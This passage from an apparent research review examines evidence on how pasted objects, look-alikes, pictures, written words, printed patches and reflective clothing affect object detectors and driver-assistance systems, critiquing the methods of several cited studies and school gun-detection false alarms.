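Gao and colleagues reran MetaOD's insertion method to compare it with their own. They used 200 scenes from KITTI, a set of driving recordings, and detectors from 2018 to 2020 that find cars using a camera, often combined with a laser scanner. MetaOD's insertions changed AP for ordinary two-dimensional boxes by 0.62 points on average, and by less than two points for every detector. This effect is very small for a method that had made about one image in ten fail under the strict rule. One would expect this if most failures involved a single object or one near the threshold, though the scenes and detectors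 also differed between the two tests.

### Cut-out edges and more realistic insertions

A pasted object has sharp, artificial edges, and its lighting may not match the scene. Rosenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that such edges may be unlike anything in the training photographs. If the edges cause the failures, a real chair in a real room might not disrupt detection.

Wang and Su tried to show that their images looked natural by comparing the directions of edges and brightness changes before and after each insertion. The average agreement was between 98.0% and 98.9%, compared with less than 50% for two unrelated photographs. But each insertion left most of the image unchanged, so a small object would score highly even if it was badly pasted. The measure also doesn't test whether the object's border disturbs a detector.

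The white and noise patches in the corner are more informative because they also had sharp borders and looked nothing like the scene, yet AP hardly changed. A sharp border far from the objects is evidently not enough to affect YOLOv2 much, although one right beside an object could have a different effect.

Pasting in an object also hides some of the background, which may have helped the detector, and better blending can't fix this. If a cut-out covers the hand next to a frisbee, for instance, the detector may miss the frisbee because the hand is gone. In the experiments, such a miss counts as an effect of the added object, even though it is partly due to what the object hides.

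Gao and colleagues made their insertions more realistic. Their program, MultiTest, picks a 3D model of a car, finds a free spot on the road, renders the car as the camera and laser scanner would record it, and then adjusts its colours to match the scene. In a user study, they compared MultiTest with cruder methods, such as pasting a car at a random position.

MultiTest's insertions changed AP for two-dimensional boxes by an average of 11.49 points when the program placed cars without guidance, and by 18.47 when it searched for insertions that caused errors. These effects are large, but they may be local. The program can add up to three cars to a scene, and these may stand in front of other cars, which are excluded from scoring only if more than 90% hidden. Failing to detect an added car also counts as an error. Realistic insertion can cause many errors, but this experiment doesn't show how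 many of them affected cars that nothing had covered.

*MObI* (2025) comes closer to testing untouched objects. It uses a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to redraw an object in a driving scene, along with the matching laser measurements. In the example shown, the detection boxes around the untouched objects stayed almost identical. But this is only one example, and the new object replaced another in the same place, which changes a scene less than filling an empty space does. The detector, BEVFusion, also used laser data, so it did not depend on images alone.

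Photographing a room before and after someone carries in a chair would avoid pasting, and the chair would cast a real shadow, unlike a cut-out. Repeated photographs of the unchanged room would provide the missing null test by showing how often detections appear and disappear for no visible reason.

### When the added object itself goes missing

In the living room, the detector often missed the elephant. Whether a detector finds an added object could depend on what the object is or where it stands. Mütze, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) investigated this in *Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?*, using Grounding DINO, three other open-vocabulary detectors and a conventional Faster R-CNN.

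They started with 179 street photographs from LostAndFound, a collection showing objects such as toys lying on the road. A diffusion model replaced the object in each photograph with something strange, based on up to four random nouns from a dictionary. After discarding failed images, the team had 3,539. They gave the detectors five vague descriptions to look for and counted an object as found if a box with a score of at least 0.1 had an IoU above 0.5 with it. These are the results for Grounding DINO with three of the descriptions:

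| Description given to the detector | Real objects missed | Generated objects missed |
|---|---|---|
| "object" | 25 of 179 (14%) | 582 of 3,539 (16%) |
| "object on the street" | 17 of 179 (9%) | 934 of 3,539 (26%) |
| "something on the street" | 79 of 179 (44%) | 1,921 of 3,539 (54%) |

When the description was "object", the detector missed real and generated objects about equally often. Changing it to "something on the street" more than tripled the misses for both kinds of object, although a person would understand the two descriptions in much the same way. This kind of failure can't occur in a detector with a fixed list of classes.

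The team then made four versions of the generated set, with different objects in the same places. For each version, they ranked the scenes by how many objects the detector missed. The four rankings were very similar, with correlations between 0.90 and 0.96, so certain scenes were difficult regardless of which generated objects they contained. Correlations with the ranking for the real objects were lower, between 0.44 and 0.61.

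The team generated 2,000 objects at random positions on the road in each of several scenes, to separate the effect of the scene from the effect of the object's position. Grounding DINO's misses formed clusters. In scenes where it had missed most objects at the original position, it reliably found them elsewhere on the road, and some scenes that had seemed easy contained difficult areas. The clusters also appeared in photographs from another collection where every added object was a robot, so differences between kinds of object can't have caused them.

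Mütze and colleagues conclude that location matters more than the kind of object. They have strong evidence that location matters, but weaker evidence that the kind of object matters less. Each version of a scene in their ranking test contained 20 random generated objects, and counting misses over all 20 averages out most differences between kinds. The rankings would therefore agree even if some kinds were much harder to detect than others. A direct comparison would put the same set of objects at the same set of positions and measure how much of the variation each factor explains.

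Moving an object also changes other things. In the random-position test on LostAndFound, the area for each new object was 100 by 130 pixels wherever it was placed, so an object far down the road would be enormous in real life. The generator may also produce clearer objects on some stretches of road than on others. The surroundings could still be part of the explanation, since moving an object changes which pixels share its receptive field. But the missed objects were the added ones, so the study does not show whether a new object on the road makes a detector miss the cars and people around it.

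The difficult areas varied by scene, detector and description. A developer who maps where Grounding DINO misses an "object on the street" would have to repeat the work for "obstacle on the street", even with the same camera pointed at the same road.

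## Look-alikes, pictures and written words taken for objects

In most of the failures so far, a poster, a coat or an added object made the detector miss something. Patterns can also make a detector report an object that isn't there or mislabel a real one. A *look-alike* is a real thing that resembles one of the detector's classes but doesn't belong to it, such as a shark that the detector labels "airplane". A *depiction* is a picture of an object, such as a life-size photograph of a man on a billboard. A *written name* is text, such as the word "dog" on a sheet of paper.

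Labelling a shark as an aeroplane is plainly wrong, but whether it is wrong to label a picture of a person as "person" depends on what the detector is for. The written word "dog" looks nothing like a dog, so it should mislead only a detector that has learned to connect pictures with language.

### Sharks labelled as aeroplanes

In *Natural Adversarial Objects*, Lau, Kim and colleagues (2021) collected unaltered photographs on which a detector had made a confident mistake. The photographs came from the training set of Open Images, a collection of about 1.9 million pictures with boxes for 600 classes. The detector was EfficientDet-D7, then one of the most accurate, trained on COCO's 80 classes.

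They kept a photograph if the detector, with a score above 0.8, either drew a box that matched no labelled object (an IoU of 0.5 or less with each of them) or drew a box that overlapped a labelled object well enough but gave it the wrong class. They ignored missed detections, which are common in crowded scenes. These criteria produced 43,860 candidates.

Many of these apparent errors were probably correct detections. Open Images has boxes only for classes that an earlier step had confirmed in the picture, so a photograph of a horse and a dog might have a box for the horse alone. If EfficientDet-D7 found the dog, its box matched no annotated box and counted as a false detection.

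To remove such cases, five people looked at each image and voted on whether the detector or the existing label was right. They also threw out objects that were blurry, partly hidden, badly boxed or merely pictures of something. This left 7,934 photographs, 18.1% of the candidates. Other annotators then drew boxes around every object in them from COCO's 80 classes, 9,943 in all.

If the team searched the whole collection, about one photograph in 240 contained an obvious and confident mistake by this detector. The share with any confident mistake must be higher, because the filter also removed real errors on blurred or hidden objects. Lowering the confidence threshold from 0.8 to 0.5 would raise it further.

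Most of the typical errors that Lau and colleagues show involve things for which COCO has no class. The detector labelled a coin "clock", a fish "bird", a moth "umbrella" and a rhinoceros "elephant". It labelled a tiger "zebra", much as other detectors labelled the horse with a giraffe's coat "giraffe". In most cases the two things look alike but have nothing else in common. For example, coins and clocks are both round and often metallic, with characters around the rim.

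The team then tested seven detectors on the collection. These are the mAP values, with COCO's for comparison:

| Detector | COCO | Natural Adversarial Objects | The same, ignoring boxes on unknown objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 21.2 | 13.5 | 22.8 |
| YOLOv3 | 33.0 | 10.0 | 17.5 |
| Mask R-CNN | 37.9 | 15.2 | 24.6 |
| RetinaNet | 39.2 | 11.1 | 19.5 |
| EfficientDet-D2 | 43.5 | 12.8 | 25.4 |
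| EfficientDet-D4 | 49.3 | 15.0 | 29.6 |
| EfficientDet-D7 | 53.4 | 13.6 | 26.6 |

(YOLOv3's COCO value comes from a different set of COCO test images.)

EfficientDet-D7 loses 74.5% of its score and Faster R-CNN loses 36.3%. The comparison is unfair to EfficientDet-D7, since every photograph was chosen because that detector got it wrong. Suppose two detectors each make a confident error on 2% of photographs, independently of each other. On a collection of the photographs that the first detector got wrong, its error rate is 100% and the second's is still 2%, even though the two are equally good.

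Real detectors share many of their errors. The six detectors that played no part in choosing the photographs also did badly, so the photographs are hard for detectors trained on COCO. The best comparison for EfficientDet-D7, which was used to choose them, is probably EfficientDet-D4, a smaller version of the same design. D4 loses 69.6% of its score. If D7 had lost the same share, it would have scored 16.2 instead of 13.6. By this estimate, using D7 to choose the photographs lowered its score by two or three points. The true effect is probably larger, since the two versions presumably make many of the same mistakes and the selection therefore lowers D4's score too.

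Lau and colleagues conclude from the similar scores of EfficientDet-D7 and Faster R-CNN that newer models are no more robust on these photographs. The way the photographs were selected makes this hard to accept. EfficientDet-D4 scored 15.0 against Faster R-CNN's 13.5, and its lead grew to almost seven points when boxes on unknown objects weren't counted. Faster R-CNN's drop may also be small because its initial score was low. It scored 21.2 on COCO, which is surprisingly low given that its close relative Mask R-CNN scored 37.9.

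The last column of the table doesn't count a box on an object outside the 80 classes as an error. EfficientDet-D7's score then rises from 13.6 to 26.6, recovering 13.0 of the 39.8 points it had lost. So about a third of its loss came from boxes on sharks, coins and other objects outside those classes. The rest came from errors on classes it had learned, such as labelling a car "motorcycle", and perhaps from unknown objects that the annotators hadn't boxed. Faster R-CNN's score rises to slightly above its COCO score.

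### The mix of objects in a test

These scores also depend on how many real objects the test contains. COCO's validation photographs have about 7.4 labelled objects each, while those in Natural Adversarial Objects have about 1.3. A few confident mistakes lower AP a lot when there are few correct boxes to offset them.

In a hypothetical collection, the detector labels each of 30 sharks "airplane" with a score of 0.9 and detects each of the real aeroplanes with a score of 0.7.

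| Real aeroplanes | Sharks labelled "airplane" | Aeroplanes found | AP for "airplane" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 | 10 | 0.25 |
| 100 | 30 | 100 | 0.77 |
| 1,000 | 30 | 1,000 | 0.97 |

The detector behaves the same way in all three rows, finding every aeroplane and mislabelling every shark. An mAP of 13.6 on a collection of look-alikes is therefore a poor guide to how often look-alikes will cause errors for a user, whose camera may never film a shark. A more sensible measure for that user is the number of false detections per hour or per thousand images of the scenes the camera films.

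### Things without a class

A COCO detector should draw no box around a shark, because COCO's 80 classes include no fish. Training teaches the detector to ignore many things outside those classes, such as trees, walls and lamp posts, because they fill the photographs and any box on them counts as an error. But this works only for things that appear in the photographs. COCO's makers found their pictures by searching for the 80 classes, so few show underwater scenes. The training set therefore has few examples to teach a detector that a grey, finned shape might not be an aeroplane.

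A common safeguard is a filter that discards detections that look unlike the training data. He, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in YOLO-based Object Detection Models*, found that around 13% of the objects detected in the photographs used to test such filters belonged to classes the detector knew. These photographs are supposed to contain only unknown objects, so the correct detections were counted as false. Lau and colleagues needed five people per image to solve the same labelling problem.

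He and colleagues then trained YOLO detectors further on things that resemble the known classes without belonging to them, teaching the detectors to give these things a low objectness score. Together with a filter, this training reduced false detections of this kind by 88% on a set of driving images, so look-alike errors are evidently not a fixed property of the design. Predicting which look-alikes a detector will meet is harder. A car company may, for example, train on lorry-shaped billboards but overlook moths.

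### Logos and plain shapes

Printed designs can resemble objects too. Shop logos are an obvious concern for traffic-sign detectors because logos and signs both tend to be simple, colourful and flat. In *Synthesizing Unrestricted False Positive Adversarial Objects Using Generative Models*, Kotuliak, Schönborn and Dan (2020) used an image generator to make logos and optimised them until a detector classified them as signs. They tested three detectors, all now old, that recognise prohibitory, mandatory and danger signs. They printed the optimised logos at 20 by 20 cm and photographed them from six positions. The detectors often classified the logos as signs, many with a confidence of 99%.

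As a control, the team printed two ordinary logos from the same generator, and the detectors didn't report a sign from any of the six positions. But two logos is a very small sample. Even if three out of four ordinary logos fooled the detectors, two chosen at random would both fail to fool them about 6% of the time.

The optimisation gives stronger evidence, at least for one of the detectors. Each search began with a random logo and succeeded once the detector's score for the chosen kind of sign had stayed above 0.9 for five steps in a row. Against the detector SSD MobileNet, only 5% of searches succeeded within 2,000 steps. A starting logo that already fooled the detector this reliably would have ended its search almost immediately, so no more than about 5% of ordinary logos can have done so. SSD MobileNet was also the weakest detector at finding real signs. Against the two Faster R-CNN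 models, 67% and 76% of searches succeeded, but these rates don't show how many of the starting logos would have worked unaltered.

The team judged that people found the optimised logos hard to tell from ordinary ones, so a person looking at a shop front could not have said which logo a detector would mistake for a danger sign.

Even the outline of a printed board can lead a detector to report an object. In *APRICOT*, Braunegg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2019) optimised 60 patches, half square and half circular, to make detectors report one of ten things, including an apple, a cat and a suitcase. Volunteers took 1,011 photographs of the printed patches in public places. With a confidence threshold of 0.3, Faster R-CNN reported the intended object in 11% of the photographs, but some object at the patch in 38%. The figures were 2% and 17% for one of the other two detectors, and 4% and 31%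 for the other.

In digital tests, the detectors often gave square patches the unintended label "kite" and circular ones "doughnut", neither of which was among the ten targets. The optimised pattern evidently triggered the detections, and the patch's outline then helped determine the label. Braunegg and colleagues report no results for unoptimised discs or squares, so it is unknown whether the outline alone would have an effect, such as making a plain red disc register as a doughnut. Some of the 38% may also come from real objects next to the patch, since a box needed an IoU of only 0.10 with the patch to count.

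### A snack bag and a clarinet

False detections have had serious consequences in American schools, where companies sell software that searches camera footage for guns. On 20 October 2025, a system made by Omnilert raised an alert about Taki Allen, a student outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. According to *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026), Allen had been eating Doritos after football practice. Police arrived with guns drawn and searched him, but there was no gun.

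Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives the order of events:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert sends an alert |
| 7:05 to 7:06 p.m. | School safety staff and a police representative review the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct |
| 7:23 p.m. | The first officer arrives |

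Staff had therefore cancelled the alert 17 minutes before the police came. Maryland's inspector general for education investigated, and The Banner, a Baltimore newspaper, reports that the principal had opened the video and enlarged it without noticing the cancellation. The investigators thought anyone could miss the message when zooming in on a phone. The software's initial mistake would have ended after two minutes if the principal had seen the cancellation.

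Accounts differ on what triggered the alert. News reports generally said the software mistook a bag of crisps for a gun. The inspector general disagreed, and attributed the alert to the position and angle of the student's hand, which was near his hip and held an unidentified item that stuck out slightly beyond his fingers. According to Matthews, the inspector general also mentioned the object's reflective properties. An Omnilert spokesperson blamed the lighting on the bag and other problems with the image.

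These accounts may describe the same thing, since a detector scores the whole region around a hand and whatever is in it. Separating them would require filming the same gesture with the bag, a phone and an empty hand, then comparing the scores. Without such a test, the incident shows that the system can mistake a harmless scene for a gun, but it doesn't show that crisp packets are a particular risk.

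Four students sued the company, the county, school officials and police officers in November 2026. Their complaint alleges that the software had put the probability of a gun at 90%, and that more than 99% of alerts in the county's schools were false. The inspector general found that Omnilert's monitoring system had filtered out 96% of the objects the software initially flagged, and that fewer than 1% of the alerts sent on to the schools between November 2023 and November 2025 required a call to the police.

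If these figures cover the same flags, fewer than one flag in 2,500 led to a justified call. The rest can't all be counted as false detections because, as Matthews points out, some alerts concerned replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look. A school would presumably want to know about a realistic replica. Still, the figures suggest that a score of 90% does not mean a 90% chance of a gun.

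If real guns are rare, nearly all alarms can be false even when the error rate is very low. The county has connected more than 7,000 cameras. If the software checked one frame per second from 7,000 cameras for ten hours a day, it would check 252 million frames daily. At one false alarm per 10 million frames, staff would receive about 25 false alarms a day, while months might pass without a visible gun. These figures show only the scale of the problem, because the real software may sample frames differently and neighbouring frames are nearly identical.

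The other well-documented alarm came from a different company's system, ZeroEyes. On 9 December 2025, Lawton Chiles Middle School in Oviedo, Florida, went into lockdown after the system flagged a student with a clarinet. WKMG's *Why AI, and a student with a clarinet* (2025) draws on the police report, which states that he was holding the instrument like a shouldered rifle. He was also dressed in camouflage. According to a news account in the AI Incident Database, he had come in a military costume for a themed dress-up day.

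An officer searched classrooms and found nothing. Dispatchers then told him that, on a closer look at the image, the rifle might be a band instrument, and he found the student in the band room. WKMG's *Student holding instrument like a gun prompts automated system* (2025) quotes the principal's message to families, which described a student holding an instrument "as if it were a weapon". A student in ordinary clothes instead of camouflage might have set off the same alarm by holding the clarinet that way.

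In both cases, people had looked at the image before the alert reached the school. According to Jacobs in *A Florida school went into lockdown after AI flagged a clarinet*, ZeroEyes sends suspected weapons to analysts who are supposed to confirm them first. Omnilert's staff also passed on the Kenwood image, which the company maintained closely resembled a gun, according to CBS News' *Baltimore County students sue over AI system*. These images were evidently ambiguous, at least at a glance, unlike the sharks and coins in Natural Adversarial Objects, which annotators kept only if anyone could easily recognise them. The school alarms are therefore better evidence about hurried review than about errors that only a machine would make.

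They also come without a total from which to calculate an error rate. Jacobs notes that ZeroEyes has published little about its accuracy or false alarms, and Undark's *As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist* (2026) found little hard data for the field as a whole. Undark also covers a fatal shooting in January 2025 at Antioch High School in Nashville, where Omnilert was running and raised no alarm. The company confirmed that the gun had not been visible to the cameras running the software, so this was a limit of the cameras rather than a missed detection.

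### Is a picture of a person a person?

Labelling a man pictured on a billboard as a "person" can be right or wrong, depending on what the detector is used for. The label is probably right if the detector captions holiday photographs, but wrong if it controls a car's brakes.

People who label images need a rule for whether to count depictions of objects. The Pascal VOC guidelines told annotators to include objects in posters and pictures if they were photorealistic, but to leave out cartoons and symbols. Open Images flags depictions so that researchers can decide whether to count them. A dataset can also mark a poster as a region to ignore, where a predicted box counts neither for nor against the detector. Lau and colleagues removed depictions from their collection, so we can learn almost nothing about posters from their scores.

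The rule affects the measured performance. Imagine a street with eight pedestrians and two photographs of people on a bus shelter.

| What the detector reports | Rule: pictures count as people | Rule: pictures don't count |
|---|---|---|
| All ten figures | Precision 100%, recall 100% | Precision 80%, recall 100% |
| Only the eight pedestrians | Precision 100%, recall 80% | Precision 100%, recall 100% |

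A detector learns the annotators' labelling rule through training. If they boxed photorealistic posters of people, the detector learned to give flat pictures of people high scores, so it is doing what it was trained to do when it later reports one.

Unlike a look-alike, a good life-size photograph of a person may have no visible difference from the real thing. Seen straight on by one camera, it can produce almost the same pixels in a single image as the person would. The differences are in the surroundings, such as a picture frame or a wall, and in depth and movement, which a single image doesn't record. A better detector of the same kind can learn to recognise picture frames, but it can't measure depth from an image that contains no information about it.

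In *Phantom of the ADAS*, Nassi and colleagues (2020) tested two commercial driver-assistance systems, the Mobileye 630 and the one in the Tesla Model X, using ordinary pictures rather than optimised patches. They projected figures onto surfaces and inserted road signs into advertisements on digital billboards. The Tesla slowed down for a projected person, and both systems accepted signs as real even when they appeared for only a fraction of a second.

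These systems are now old. Each also includes more than a detector, so the tests can't show which part failed. The detector may have correctly found the shape of a person or a sign, and perhaps another part of the system should have decided whether the shape belonged to a solid object. The team's proposed fix divides the work in the same way, leaving the detector unchanged and adding small networks that check whether each detected object's light, surface, context and depth are plausible.

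### When a detector reads the label

Training a detector on a fixed list of classes does little to teach it to read. Nothing in ordinary training would teach it to link the written word "dog" to the animal, for example. The exceptions are words that nearly always appear on the same object. "STOP" is part of a stop sign, one of COCO's 80 classes, so the letters may contribute to the detector's score for that class, as the red octagon does.

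The best-known model that learns from pictures and captions is CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. It has one network for images and one for text, and each turns its input into a list of numbers. Training on batches of captioned pictures adjusts both networks so that each picture's list is closer to its own caption's list than to any other caption's in the batch.

Captions often repeat words that are visible in the picture. A photograph of a shop front with "Bakery" over the door is likely to have "bakery" in its caption. A network trained to match pictures with captions will do so more easily if it can read the sign, so training rewards reading. Training does not require the network to distinguish the word for a thing from the thing itself, so the network can represent a picture of the written word "bakery" much as it represents pictures of bakeries.

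In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh and colleagues (2021) showed CLIP an apple, which it recognised correctly. When they stuck a handwritten paper note reading "iPod" on the apple, CLIP labelled the picture "iPod" with over 99% confidence. The note is a non-optimised pattern. In the simple points model used earlier for the horse and the giraffe, a written name is another source of points, alongside shape and surface, and in this picture it outweighed both.

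CLIP classifies whole images, but several open-vocabulary detectors build on it or learn from captions in a similar way. RegionCLIP, for instance, adapts CLIP to score separate regions of an image. In *Defense-Prefix for Preventing Typographic Attacks on CLIP*, Azuma and Matsui (2023) found that misleading words in an image also make RegionCLIP misclassify objects. Their remedy leaves the detector unchanged and puts a specially trained token before every class name, so that the text for "dog" matches pictures of the written word less closely and pictures of the animal more closely. This recovered part of the lost performance.

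Written words may affect detectors less than they affect CLIP itself, for two reasons. A detector scores many boxes, and a small label fills only a small part of a box around a large object. A detector also reports only the classes the user lists. If those are "person" and "car", a note reading "iPod" can't produce an "iPod" box, though it could still lower the score of whatever it covers. A sign reading "car" is a greater risk with that list, and a lorry with a company name that includes "car" may be too.

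Text on objects is also usually accurate. A van marked "ambulance" is normally an ambulance, and a detector that can read the word will find the van more easily from an odd angle. Training a detector to ignore all text would lose this benefit, so a remedy should aim to make the detector weigh the text against the object's shape.

Testing whether a detector reads words requires a different control from the grey panel used for posters. A label reading "dog" on a cat hides part of the cat, adds a white rectangle and supplies a word, and each of these could change the output. The useful comparison is with three other labels of the same size in the same place: a blank one, one with a made-up word such as "dax", and one reading "cat". If the blank label does as much harm as the "dog" label, the cause is occlusion. If only the "dog" label produces a "dog" box, and the "cat" label raises the score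 for the cat, the detector is reading the words.

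## From single images to cameras and vehicles

Most of the experiments so far counted failures in separate images. A surveillance camera or a car records perhaps 30 images, or *frames*, per second, and its software usually combines the detector with other components. A *tracker* links the detector's boxes from frame to frame and keeps a record of each object for a short time after the detector loses it. A car may also have radar. Missing an object in one frame therefore rarely matters, but missing it in many consecutive frames can.

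### Runs of missed frames

Suppose a detector misses a person in a share *q* of frames and the misses are independent. The chance that it misses the person in *k* frames in a row is then *q*^*k*. With *q* = 0.1 and *k* = 10, which is a third of a second of video at 30 frames per second, the chance is one in ten billion. In an hour of video (108,000 frames), the chance of any such run is about one in 100,000.

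Real misses are not independent. A printed shirt, its wearer, the background and the light look almost the same from one frame to the next, so whatever made the detector miss the person is probably still there a thirtieth of a second later. One simple model uses a second number, *r*, for the chance of a miss in a frame that follows a miss. The chance of *k* misses in a row is then *q* × *r*^(*k*−1).

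| Chance of a miss straight after a miss (*r*) | 1 frame | 5 frames | 10 frames | 30 frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (independent) | 10% | 0.001% | 0.00000001% | practically zero |
| 90% | 10% | 6.6% | 3.9% | 0.5% |
| 100% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |

The detector misses the person in 10% of frames in every row. In the top row, a tracker would fill in nearly all the missed frames, but in the bottom row one person in ten is never detected. Users therefore can't work out from a per-frame failure rate how often a system will fail to track someone, unless the experimenters also report how the misses cluster.

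### A vase behind a sheet of Plexiglas

Jefferson and Ortiz Marrero (2020), in *Robust Assessment of Real-World Adversarial Examples*, measured this clustering, although their main aim was to compare optimised patches. They filmed a green vase through a sheet of Plexiglas, with the camera 5 inches from the sheet. They left the sheet bare or stuck on either a plain white square or one of three optimised patches, each 2 inches wide. They also varied the vase's distance from the sheet, the type of bulb and the alignment of vase and patch. They ran the old detector YOLOv2 on 500 frames for each combination.

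These are the numbers of frames in which it found the vase when the vase stood in the centre:

| Distance behind the sheet | Halogen, no patch | Halogen, white square | LED, no patch | LED, white square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 inch | 182 | 500 | 0 | 500 |
| 5 inches | 404 | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| 10 inches | 500 | 0 | 500 | 456 |
| 15 inches | 298 | 0 | 500 | 0 |
| 20 inches | 499 | 0 | 500 | 0 |

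With the white square, the detector found the vase in 54% of frames over all 20 combinations. If detections had been independent from frame to frame, nearly every combination would have produced between 235 and 300. Instead, seven produced 500 and seven produced none. A tracker would not have helped in the seven with none, because it needs at least one detection to start from. This is an extreme case because nothing in the scene moved, but a parked car or a person waiting at a kerb is not very different.

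At long range, the white square probably disrupted detection by occluding the vase. The square was much closer to the camera, so it blocked a region 10 inches wide when the vase was 20 inches behind it, compared with 2.4 inches when the vase was 1 inch behind it. The paper also suggests occlusion, but calls for further tests.

At 1 inch the square had the opposite effect. Under the LED bulb, YOLOv2 never detected the uncovered vase but always detected it with the white square in front. Jefferson and Ortiz Marrero suspect that the detector handles very large objects badly and that the square somehow gave it useful context. YOLOv2 also often labelled the vase "bottle", even without a patch. Someone who had filmed only the patched vase could easily have blamed the patch for that label.

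To allow for such baseline errors, the paper scores each patch by how much it reduces the share of frames with a detection, on average, compared with no patch. The white square of office paper scored 0.241, so it hid the vase better than one of the three patches optimised to hide vases, which scored 0.135. The other two optimised patches scored 0.536 and 0.424.

### Distance and light

In *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters*, Bagley, Meakin and colleagues (2025) used life-sized cardboard cut-outs of six celebrities to keep the pose the same in every trial. A digital screen in front of each cut-out showed an optimised patch, random noise or plain black. The camera stood 2 to 9 metres away. Although the study is recent, the optimised patches in its physical tests were made for YOLOv2, an older detector.

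As the camera moved away, the detector's scores for the cut-outs generally fell, even with the black screen or the noise. So if a detector loses a person in a patterned shirt at 9 metres, distance may be the main reason. Because the black screen also hid part of the body, the study can isolate the effect of the pattern but can't measure how much the screen itself lowered the scores.

Distance matters a great deal to a car. At 40 km/h, a car that brakes at 7 metres per second squared needs about 9 metres to stop, so it has to detect a pedestrian from further away than any distance in this experiment. If scores keep falling beyond 9 metres, many pedestrians will be close to the confidence threshold at the moment when the car has to react, and an ordinary pattern could then push them below it. (Car cameras have different lenses and resolutions, so the distances themselves may not carry over.)

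In *Breaking the Illusion* (2024), Schack, Petrovic and Saukh tested printed patches on an indoor scene of household objects and a picture of a person. Without a patch, YOLOv5 gave the tennis racket an average score of 0.915 and the bottle 0.670, but the vase only 0.141, so they dropped the vase from further tests.

They also used a patch of random noise to check whether larger optimised patches were covering too much of the object. They accepted a result only if the score with noise was at least 0.3 higher than with the optimised patch. At 16 by 16 cm, the plant and the bottle have no valid result, presumably because noise had already lowered their scores too far. But they can't have applied this rule to every value they published. The plant still scored 0.80 with a 4 cm optimised patch, so the rule would have required an impossible score of at least 1.10 with noise. They don't give the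 scores with noise, so the size of the occlusion effect is unknown.

The experiment is also a reason to distrust digital simulations of lighting. The team changed the colour of the light with a lamp, then simulated the change in software as closely as they could. With the same optimised patch in the scene, YOLOv3's mAP was 0.40 under the real lamp and 0.14 in the simulation. Simulations may also misrepresent how a printed shirt looks at dusk.

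### Vehicles seen from above

For *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models*, Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) filmed a Jeep from a drone in the Californian desert, mostly from about 120 metres up. They used four versions of Faster R-CNN, three of them trained further on aerial or satellite pictures.

They first pasted patches into existing test images. As a control, they used the random pattern that each optimisation had started from. For the version trained on aerial photographs of cars, a random patch 160 pixels wide lowered mAP from 0.45 to 0.40, and one 320 pixels wide lowered it to 0.27. For the version trained on drone pictures of a military vehicle, neither size of random patch changed the mAP of 0.71. The optimised patches reduced it to 0.14 and 0.02.

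Then they printed the optimised patches, some 4 feet (1.2 metres) wide, and attached them to the Jeep or laid them on the ground. They found no frame in which a patch worked as intended. In the example frames, the detector still drew a box around the Jeep when a patch was on its roof, although it labelled the Jeep a truck or, at close range, a building. Scale is a likely reason the patches failed, since shrinking a patch to 89.5% of its size in a digital test removed its effect.

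The team did not test printed photographs or ordinary textures. But the roof patches covered part of the Jeep and added bright, unusual colours, as an ordinary banner would. The patches didn't hide the Jeep from the detector, which suggests that a banner of the same size wouldn't either.

A more recent digital test suggests the opposite. In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026), Woo and Lee pasted patches on or around cars in aerial pictures and ran the old detector YOLOv3. The last column uses the same calculation as the earlier comparisons with grey and noise patches.

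| Where the patch went | mAP, no patch | mAP, random patch | mAP, optimised patch | Share of the loss that the random patch also causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the roof | 56.22 | 20.01 | 5.98 | 72% |
| Three strips around the car | 56.22 | 27.28 | 7.46 | 59% |
| A strip on each side | 56.22 | 39.65 | 10.85 | 37% |

Woo and Lee conclude that the optimised patterns, rather than occlusion or placement, are the main cause of the drop in performance. Their mAP values don't support this for the roof, where a random patch causes nearly three quarters of the loss. Their other measure, the average reduction in objectness, supports their conclusion better, since a random patch on the roof lowers objectness by 29% and the optimised one lowers it by 73%. A modest fall in scores can still reduce AP a lot if it changes the ranking of the boxes.

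The effect of the strips is more surprising, because they lie around the car instead of on it. Random strips lowered mAP by 29 points, whereas white or noisy squares in the corner of an image had barely affected YOLOv2. The strips are much closer to the target, and they hide the road and shadows that help identify a small car from above. False detections on the strips may also have lowered mAP, but they can't fully explain the drop, because objectness for the real cars fell by 21%.

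It is still unclear whether random panels would do this to real cars. The paper's physical results, which come from a 2022 study according to its table, compare printed optimised patches with untreated cars but include no random panel. Printed patches on the roof generally worked better than patches around the car, the reverse of the digital ranking for objectness. The digital effect of random strips may therefore not hold outdoors either.

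### Reflective clothing and automatic braking

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by American insurers, tested complete cars instead of detectors. Kidd and Spivey (2024), in *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, drove three cars from the 2023 model year at 40 km/h towards an adult-sized mannequin that was crossing the road in the dark. The mannequin wore one of four outfits:

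- black clothes;
- black clothes with a reflective jacket;
- black clothes with reflective strips, placed to bring out the movements of a walking person;
- white clothes.

The lamps at the crossing provided 0, 10 or 20 lux. The federal government recommends 20 lux, according to Safety+Health's *Some automatic braking tech may not recognize hi-vis clothing, IIHS says*. The tests covered every combination of clothing and lighting with low beams, but only black clothes on an unlit road with high beams.

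| Car | Trials that ended in a collision | Speed reduction: black clothes, unlit road, low beams | The same with high beams | Speed reduction with reflective strips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda CR-V | 84% | 0% | 40% | 0% |
| Mazda CX-5 | 88% | 30% | 68% | 0% |
| Subaru Forester | 2% | 100% in all but one trial of any kind | 100% in all but one trial of any kind | 100% in all but one trial of any kind |

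The reflective strips are a non-optimised pattern, made to help human drivers see the wearer. On an unlit road, the Mazda slowed from 40 to about 28 km/h for a pedestrian in plain black, but did not slow when the same clothes had strips. The Honda did not slow for either outfit on the unlit road, so that comparison can't show whether the strips had an effect. With street lighting, it slowed somewhat for black clothes but not for clothes with strips.

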